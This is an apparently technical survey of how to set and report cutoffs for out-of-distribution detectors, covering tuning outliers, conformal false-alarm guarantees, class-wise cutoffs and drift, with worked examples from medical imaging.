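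The tests on unrelated images used a different kind of outlier from the ones used for tuning. For example, a detector tuned on digits, photographs and noise might have to flag an X-ray of a wrist. Many detectors still worked, which is mild evidence that a cutoff can transfer from one kind of far OOD to another. This fits the four-population model, where a wide range of cutoffs works for far OOD.

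The failure on unseen conditions has more to do with overlapping scores than with transfer between near and far OOD. Cao and colleagues tuned each detector on one unseen condition and tested it on the other three, so both sets of outliers were near OOD. If ID and OOD errors follow bell curves with the same spread, the best possible balanced accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The near OOD inputs in the model have d = 1.5, which gives 77%. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to d = 0.25. A detector that does no better than chance at its best cutoff therefore has nearly the same average score for both groups.

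In their plots of the autoencoder's codes, X-rays with unseen conditions lay among the ID images, while the other two categories were easy to separate from them. This also suggests overlap, but only indirectly, because images with similar codes can have different reconstruction errors. Misplaced cutoffs could also explain some of the failures. An enlarged heart changes much more of an X-ray than a nodule does, so a cutoff tuned on enlarged hearts may be too high for nodules.

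None of these tests tuned a cutoff on one category and applied it to another, so they don't measure what would happen if a hospital tuned its detector on photographs of hands and then received X-rays showing an unseen disease. With scores that overlap this much, though, the hospital would gain little from tuning on better outliers.

Cao and colleagues used the same code as OD-test for the methods the two studies share, but found nearly the opposite ranking. Their best detector on average was a binary classifier that used the diagnostic network's internal features. They attribute the reversal to the different data and tasks, and suspect that the classifier benefited from having three outlier datasets for tuning instead of one. In the frontal chest evaluation, the extra tuning datasets could have helped only with unrelated images, because the other two categories had a single tuning group.

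### Detectors with more to tune

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) revisits the choice of tuning outliers, testing five detectors that use a classifier's internal features. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images. The other four change the features before computing a score. For example, ReAct limits unusually large values, and ASH removes small ones.

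They tuned each detector separately on three kinds of outlier: images of random noise, *adversarial* images (familiar images with tiny changes designed to mislead the classifier), and, in their own proposal, classes left out of the classifier's training. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, so their results show how the tuning outliers affect the score itself. For example, tuning sets the level at which ReAct limits a feature.

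The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, averaged over the six OOD datasets that Mondal and colleagues used.

| Detector | Parameters to tune | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
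| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

PLF came last when tuned on noise and second when tuned on left-out classes, while ASH did the reverse. The ranking in the final column is uncertain because the five averages are within three percentage points of each other and results on single datasets often varied by a point or more between runs. The losses from tuning on noise are much clearer, and were largest for the two detectors with the most parameters, which Mondal and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The two-sided cutoff has a similar weakness, since fitting a second number to the tuning outliers can make the rule work less well on other kinds.

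Results on individual shifts can change even when the average stays steady. ASH had an AUROC of 83.1% on MNIST digits when tuned on adversarial images, but 73.8% when tuned on left-out classes. On house numbers, it did better when tuned on left-out classes, with 84.4% compared with 80.0% when tuned on adversarial images.

Near and far OOD can also favour different tuning sets. Mondal and colleagues tested PLF on a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, with these results:

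| PLF tuned on | SSB-Hard (near OOD) | Textures (far OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.5% | 95.4% |
| Left-out classes | 73.8% | 90.3% |

VRA showed the same trade-off, and both detectors showed it by smaller margins on a second type of network. Tuning on noise worked well for Textures but poorly for near OOD, meaning unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones. A developer who tested only on Textures would therefore choose the wrong tuning set for near OOD.

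Standard benchmarks have a related problem. OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests, tunes detectors for its ImageNet classifiers on images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of its far OOD test datasets. On ImageNet-200, a version with 200 classes, all five detectors did better on far OOD when tuned on these images than when tuned on left-out classes, by 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points. The near OOD results differed by at most 0.6 points, in either direction. Part of the gain on far OOD may come from tuning on images like those in the test.

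### Two results that favour transfer

The 2017 paper that introduced ODIN reported similar results whichever outlier dataset was used to tune the detector. Tuning set two parameters, one that softens the classifier's probabilities and one that controls the size of a small change to the image. The cutoff was chosen using only in-distribution images, so that 95% of them were accepted. The tuning outliers could therefore affect the score but not the share of in-distribution images wrongly rejected, which was fixed at 5%.

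This is compatible with the later findings, since KNN and ASH also had steady averages. But a method can have the same average performance after different kinds of tuning and still do better on some kinds of test data than others. The single ODIN cutoff that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set on ID images worked far better on Tiny ImageNet than on house numbers.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave a classifier an extra output that estimates its confidence. They found a usable cutoff without OOD tuning data by substituting ID images that the classifier got wrong. Using misclassified images this way makes sense for a confidence score, because a classifier should be less confident both on images it gets wrong and on images it has never learned to recognise.

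Neither study used reconstruction error, and there is less reason to expect misclassified images to work as substitutes for outliers with that score. A classifier can confuse two lung conditions on an X-ray that an autoencoder reconstructs well. In the four-population model, suppose correctly classified inputs have a mean error of 10 and misclassified ones a mean of 11. Maximising Youden's J on these two groups would put the cutoff at 10.5 and flag 40% of the correctly classified inputs.

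### Separate cutoffs for nine anomalies

*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, covers nine types of anomaly but resets its cutoff for each one to keep the TPR at 95%, so it doesn't test whether a cutoff transfers between types. This is a reasonable way to compare how hard the types are to detect, but it has the drawback that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise in per-dataset cutoffs.

In the four-population model, catching 95% of near OOD inputs requires a cutoff of 9.7, which flags 56% of ID inputs. For far OOD inputs, the cutoff that catches 95% is 18.7, and it causes almost no false alarms. A table with these two false positive rates would correctly show that far OOD is easier to detect, but would leave out that the cutoff of 18.7 catches only about 0.2% of near OOD inputs.

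### How much of this applies to reconstruction error

Of these experiments, only OD-test freely varies which kinds of outlier a reconstruction-error cutoff is tuned and tested on, and its main results are averages over all of them. The medical benchmark tunes and tests such cutoffs within the same category. Its strongest result, on unseen conditions, is evidence that the errors overlap. Mondal and colleagues give the clearest figures on the choice of tuning outliers, but for scores computed from a classifier's features. Their results give developers a reason to fit as few numbers as possible to tuning outliers, but don't show how much accuracy an autoencoder would lose.

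The missing measurement would take little compute. With one trained autoencoder and eight outlier datasets, developers would compute the reconstruction errors once for each outlier dataset and once for the held-out ID data. They could then tune a cutoff on each outlier dataset and apply it to the other seven, which gives 56 results without retraining. Reporting both the false positive rate and the share of missed OOD inputs for each pair would show which transfers fail, and whether they fail through false alarms or misses. Adding the result for the best cutoff on each target dataset would separate the loss due to a misplaced cutoff from the loss due to overlap between ID and OOD errors.

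## Setting a cutoff when the coming shift is unknown

Developers who don't know which OOD inputs will arrive can still limit false alarms, because only ID inputs can cause them. Setting the cutoff at a percentile of held-out ID errors limits the false alarm rate approximately, and a small correction guarantees the limit.

### What held-out data can guarantee

Suppose developers have m held-out ID errors and want an FPR of at most α. They use the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up. For m = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. If a new ID input comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, and the detector flags it only if it is among the five largest. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5%, or less if some errors are tied.

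This is a form of *conformal prediction*. According to Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, it requires only that the held-out and new inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be good. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) makes the point about model quality for a different kind of generative model, where a poor model leads to more misses but doesn't change the FPR.

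The guarantee requires at least 19 held-out inputs for an FPR of 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. With only ten held-out errors and α = 0.05, the formula sets the cutoff at the 11th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only safe choice is to flag nothing.

The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets that developers might have drawn. A hospital has only one set, and its cutoff may be too low. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the damage. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the set,

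FPR ≤ α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 4.3 percentage points. This limit is loose because it holds for every possible cutoff at once. If there are no ties, the true FPR of the rule above follows a known distribution, which gives a tighter limit. For a target of 5%, the two limits at 95% confidence are:

| Held-out ID inputs | FPR limit from DKW | Tighter limit |
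|---|---|---|
| 99 | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.4% | 5.4% |

None of these limits holds if new ID inputs differ from the held-out ones. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 combinations of networks and datasets across images, text and documents, using detectors that scored inputs by their distance to stored examples. With a target FPR of 10%, a cutoff set on training-side data wrongly flagged 19.4% of ID test inputs, compared with 10.0% for one set on held-out test data.

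### Why nothing similar holds for misses

Any detector with a nonzero FPR has a TPR of zero on at least one OOD distribution: the ID distribution with every input that the detector flags removed. This distribution differs from the ID one because the detector flags some ID inputs, yet the detector accepts every input from it. More ID data would change which inputs the detector accepts, but some OOD distribution would still lie entirely among them.

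These OOD inputs are harmless because they look like ordinary ID inputs. But a real detector also accepts some clearly unusual inputs, such as the smooth images in the four-population model. If an OOD source produced only such images, the detector would miss almost all of them.

As Balachandran notes, Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that OOD detection is not learnable without restrictions on the OOD distribution. Restrictions can make a guarantee possible. For example, if developers could assume that OOD errors are normally distributed with a mean of at least 13 and a standard deviation of 2, a cutoff of 13.29 (the 95th percentile of ID errors in the four-population model) would catch at least 44% of OOD inputs. The practical methods all rely on some such assumption, though usually a less explicit one.

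### Tuning for the worst of several outlier sets

Developers who have several outlier sets can choose the cutoff with the best worst-case performance across them. This helps when they don't know the proportions in which the different kinds of outlier will arrive. If a cutoff catches at least 60% of each kind, it also catches at least 60% of any mixture of them, because the mixture's TPR is a weighted average of the TPRs for each kind. This method doesn't protect against a kind of outlier that is missing from the sets.

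The worst-case cutoff depends on how developers define "worst". Suppose they maximise the lowest balanced accuracy across the OOD sets in the four-population model. With only near and far OOD sets, this gives a cutoff of 11.5, which is the best cutoff for near OOD, and the far set has no effect. Adding smooth images makes the method useless, because balanced accuracy on them is below 50% at every useful cutoff, and flagging nothing or everything scores 50%.

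They can avoid this by measuring how far each cutoff falls short of the best possible result for each kind of shift, then choosing the cutoff whose largest shortfall is smallest. For near and far OOD, that cutoff is about 12.75, and adding the smooth images hardly changes it.

| Kind of OOD input | Best possible balanced accuracy | At a cutoff of 12.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Far | 99.9% | 95.8% |
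| Smooth images | 50.0% | 45.8% |

This cutoff raises the FPR to 8.5%, which may be too high for a hospital. Small outlier sets also make the measured worst case unreliable. Suppose a detector catches half the outliers of every kind, and developers test it on ten kinds with 20 images each. The lowest measured TPR would typically be about 33%, and they would lower the cutoff because of chance variation.

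### Left-out classes as stand-in outliers

If developers have no outliers, they can make some from their own training data. Mondal and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Leave out a few classes at random and train a new classifier on the rest. The left-out images are OOD for this classifier.
2. Repeat with other random choices of classes.
3. Find the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all these classifiers.
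4. Repeat for different numbers of left-out classes, and choose the number whose settings do best on freshly drawn samples.
5. Use those settings with the original classifier, which was trained on every class.

This method assumes that future OOD inputs will resemble unfamiliar classes from the same collection, so it suits near-OOD inputs with a semantic shift. It does not account for changes such as blur or a new scanner.

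A fair test is whether the stand-ins work as well as real outliers. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark tunes on Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of its near OOD test datasets. The near OOD results were:

| Detector | Tuned on Tiny ImageNet | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| PLF | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| VRA | 88.9% | 87.4% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 87.5% |
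| ASH | 75.3% | 78.0% |

The stand-ins were a little worse for the two detectors with the most settings, although their advantage over noise had been largest for those detectors. The number of left-out classes made little difference. On ImageNet-200, ASH's average AUROC was 88.4% with 10 classes left out and 89.3% with 40. The main drawback is the amount of training required. The search on CIFAR-10 involved training 50 classifiers, and Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the method would require a lot of compute for large language models.

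Mondal and colleagues tuned classifier-based scores, but developers could adapt the method to a reconstruction-error cutoff by training autoencoders without one class, such as the pneumonia X-rays. Retraining changes the errors, so developers should carry over the best percentile of held-out ID errors rather than the cutoff itself. That percentile could still depend heavily on which class they leave out. Yamaç and colleagues found that autoencoders catch some unfamiliar digits far more easily than others.

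Synthetic outliers are less useful for setting a cutoff. Karzanov and Detyniecki create artificial features whose scores lie between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the ID scores, and train the classifier to separate them from real ones. This training may improve the score, but a cutoff tuned on such outliers would mostly reproduce the percentiles that defined them.

### Separate cutoffs for each class

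A single cutoff can miss its target FPR in every class even when it meets the target overall. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this with detectors based on a classifier's outputs. With one cutoff meant to flag 5% of ID images, the FPR ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% across the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 27% across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

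When the false positive rate (FPR) differs between classes, the overall FPR depends on how common each class is. Suppose a detector flags 2.5% of X-rays with healthy lungs and 8.8% of those with pneumonia. If pneumonia rises from 10% of X-rays to 50% during an epidemic, the overall FPR rises from 3.1% to 5.7%, even though each kind of X-ray looks the same as before.

Guarrera and colleagues instead set a cutoff for each class that the classifier can predict. On CIFAR-10, this put every class's FPR between 5.0% and 5.1%. They almost certainly measured these rates on the same images they used to set the cutoffs, because with 1,000 new images per class, chance alone would spread the rates by about 0.7 percentage points. Setting a cutoff for each predicted class is still sound, because the conformal rule works for each one separately.

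Averaged over many OOD datasets, the share of OOD images missed rose from 39% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and from 57% to 65% on ImageNet, but fell from 73% to 71% on CIFAR-100. Guarrera and colleagues also point out that rare classes have too few images for a meaningful cutoff. The conformal formula requires at least 19 held-out images per class for an FPR of 5%.

The trade-off was sharper in a study of mouse livers by Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained a network to label each pixel of a tissue slide as healthy or as one of several known lesions, and to flag anything else as OOD. For testing, they held back dying single cells, which are near OOD, and faults in staining or processing, which are far OOD. The known lesions scored differently from healthy tissue, so a cutoff that suited the pooled data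 flagged many of these lesions as OOD.

| Mistake | One cutoff | Class-wise cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesions flagged as OOD | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Unseen anomalies taken for known lesions | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Unseen anomalies taken for healthy tissue | 0.30% | 0.11% |

Class-wise cutoffs moved many of the unseen anomalies into the wrong category, but hardly any passed as healthy. That may be a good trade-off for a pathologist who examines every lesion anyway. The single cutoff accepted 98.6% of ID pixels, while the class-wise cutoffs accepted 99.6% of each class, so the looser setting probably accounts for some of the change.

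Developers without class labels can use clusters instead. One detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) looks for unsafe inputs to language models. It groups safe inputs into clusters, adapts a sparse autoencoder to each cluster, and uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score. Its AUROC was between 79% and 92% on six models. The unsafe inputs fell mostly into a few clusters, so Chen and colleagues also rescale the scores in each cluster using labels for less than 1% of the data. This brings back a milder form of the original problem, because a new kind of unsafe input could fall into other clusters.

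### Dividing the false-alarm budget

Different scores detect different shifts, so developers may want to use several. If two scores each flag at most 2.5% of in-distribution inputs, together they flag at most 5%, however the scores are related. The 5% doesn't need to be split equally between them.

Suppose the detector in the four-population model also uses a second score, such as one based on the size of the compressed image file. This score is independent of the reconstruction error for ID inputs, puts smooth images four standard deviations above the ID average, and doesn't help detect near-OOD inputs.

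| FPR allowed for reconstruction error | FPR allowed for second score | Near OOD flagged | Smooth images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 44% | 0.01% |
| 4% | 1% | 41% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 34% | 98% |

A fifth of the budget is enough to catch nearly all the smooth images, but it lowers detection of near-OOD inputs by three percentage points. An equal split lowers it by ten points and catches few additional smooth images.

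Giving part of the budget to a second score lowers the detection rate if that score detects nothing new. Balachandran gave half the budget to a second score based on suspicious inputs that the detector had collected during use. At the median, the second score caught no additional OOD inputs, and the TPR was 11 percentage points lower than it would have been with the whole budget on the first score.

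A fixed split also wastes part of the budget when two scores flag the same ID inputs. If they always agree, two limits of 2.5% give a total of 2.5%, not 5%. Bomatter and colleagues avoid this by combining the scores before setting the cutoff. They convert each score to its percentile among ID inputs and take the higher of the two. An input at the 60th percentile on one score and the 99th on the other gets a combined score of 0.99. Developers can then set a single cutoff on fresh ID data, which accounts for any overlap. Bomatter and colleagues combine two statistical tests of a generative model's output, but the same steps would work for a reconstruction error and a distance in the code.

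### When the cutoff follows the data

ID data change over time. For example, a new scanner may raise every reconstruction error. The cutoff can be recomputed from recent inputs, but without labels to filter them, those inputs will include OOD ones.

Suppose 10% of recent inputs are far OOD, and developers set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the errors of all recent inputs. The far OOD inputs have the highest errors, so half of them make up the entire top 5%. In the four-population model, this raises the cutoff from 13.29 to 22. The detector then catches half of the far OOD inputs instead of all of them, and it misses almost every near OOD input.

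Leaving out the flagged inputs causes the opposite problem. Even without drift or OOD inputs, each update removes the highest ID errors before computing the next 95th percentile, so the FPR rises from 5% to 9.75% after one update and to 14.3% after two.

Balachandran studied a related problem in detectors that update the examples they use to score inputs, and called it *self-poisoning*. Some of these detectors add the most normal-looking inputs to a bank of ID examples, while others add the most suspicious ones to a dictionary of OOD examples. The dictionary did far more damage because it takes in a fixed share of every batch, and when OOD inputs arrive in bursts, many batches contain none. The detector then stores ID inputs as OOD examples, which makes similar ID inputs look more suspicious from then on.

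Balachandran models this with a straight line. If ρ is the share of wrong entries in the dictionary, the share of wrong entries among new ones is q = a + bρ. The dictionary settles where the two are equal, at

ρ* = a/(1 − b)

provided b is below 1 and the result is no higher than 1. The measured values were about 0.05 for a and 0.945 for b, which gives a ρ* of about 0.9. A direct error rate of 5% thus grows eighteenfold, because wrong entries bring in more wrong entries. In the experiments, over 90% of the dictionary did consist of ID inputs.

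When at most 10% of inputs were OOD and they came in bursts, updating the dictionary detector lowered its AUROC by an average of 16.3 percentage points. In a repeat with new random seeds, the drop was 11.4 points. OOD inputs entering the ID bank lowered AUROC by only 2.6 points. Judging new entries against a fixed set of ID examples, and never against the dictionary, stopped the dictionary from influencing its own updates and kept the share of wrong entries to about 11% or less in the main experiments. But this didn't improve detection over a detector that never updates.

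This loss of AUROC can't occur if the autoencoder's weights stay fixed, because updating the cutoff doesn't change the order of the errors. It becomes possible again if developers retrain the autoencoder on inputs it accepted.

### Drift and contamination can look identical

Balachandran also proposes a way to set a cutoff on unlabelled data without exceeding the target FPR, α. If at most a share π of recent inputs is OOD, the cutoff is set so that only a share α(1 − π) of all recent inputs scores above it, with a further margin for sampling error. Even if every flagged input were ID, the FPR would be at most α(1 − π)/(1 − π) = α. Developers must assume or estimate π, and estimating it requires further assumptions.

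In 1,695 tests with drifting data and a target of 10%, the FPR averaged 4.2% and never exceeded the target. The median detector kept 67% of the TPR it would have had with a cutoff set on labelled ID data. A proof in the same preprint shows that some loss of TPR is unavoidable without labels.

The proof compares two situations. Take α = 10%, and let τ₀ be the old cutoff, which 10% of the original ID inputs exceed.

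- In the first, there are no OOD inputs, but the ID data have drifted so that 14.5% of them now exceed τ₀.
- In the second, the ID data haven't changed, but 5% of inputs are OOD. Their scores all exceed τ₀ and are distributed just like those of the top 10% of ID inputs. Together, 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5% of inputs exceed τ₀.

The scores have exactly the same distribution in both situations, so any rule that sees only unlabelled scores must treat them alike. To keep the FPR at 10% in the first, it can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the inputs above τ₀. In the second, it therefore catches at most 69% of the OOD inputs, whereas the old cutoff would have caught them all. In general, the highest possible TPR is

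κ = α/(π + α(1 − π))

The limit applies to OOD inputs that imitate the most unusual ID inputs. Other OOD inputs can be easier to catch, so, as Balachandran acknowledges, the measured 67% doesn't show that the method is close to the best possible on real data.

A few labels remove the ambiguity. If a radiologist checks a random sample of recent X-rays and confirms 99 as ID, the conformal rule applies again. The sample must come from all recent inputs, including those the detector flagged, or the cutoff will drift downwards.

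### What to state about a detector

A report on a detector should give its cutoff, the rule and data used to set it, and the FPR on ID inputs not used for training or for setting the cutoff. It should also give the number of these inputs, because 500 false alarms among 10,000 inputs are much stronger evidence for an FPR of 5% than 5 among 100. If some classes or hospitals have a much higher FPR than others, the report should list them.

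An evaluation should give the TPR for each kind of shift at the chosen cutoff, because an average would hide the differences. For the four-population detector with a cutoff of 13.29, the average TPR is 48%, which is far from the TPR for either far OOD or smooth images. With 100 test images of each kind, the TPR for near OOD would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a detector that caught all 100 far OOD images could still miss 3% of such images in use.

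An AUROC for each kind of shift helps readers judge whether a low TPR comes from the cutoff or the score. The report should also list the untested kinds of shift and include when and where the ID data were collected, so that a hospital with a newer scanner knows to measure the FPR again.
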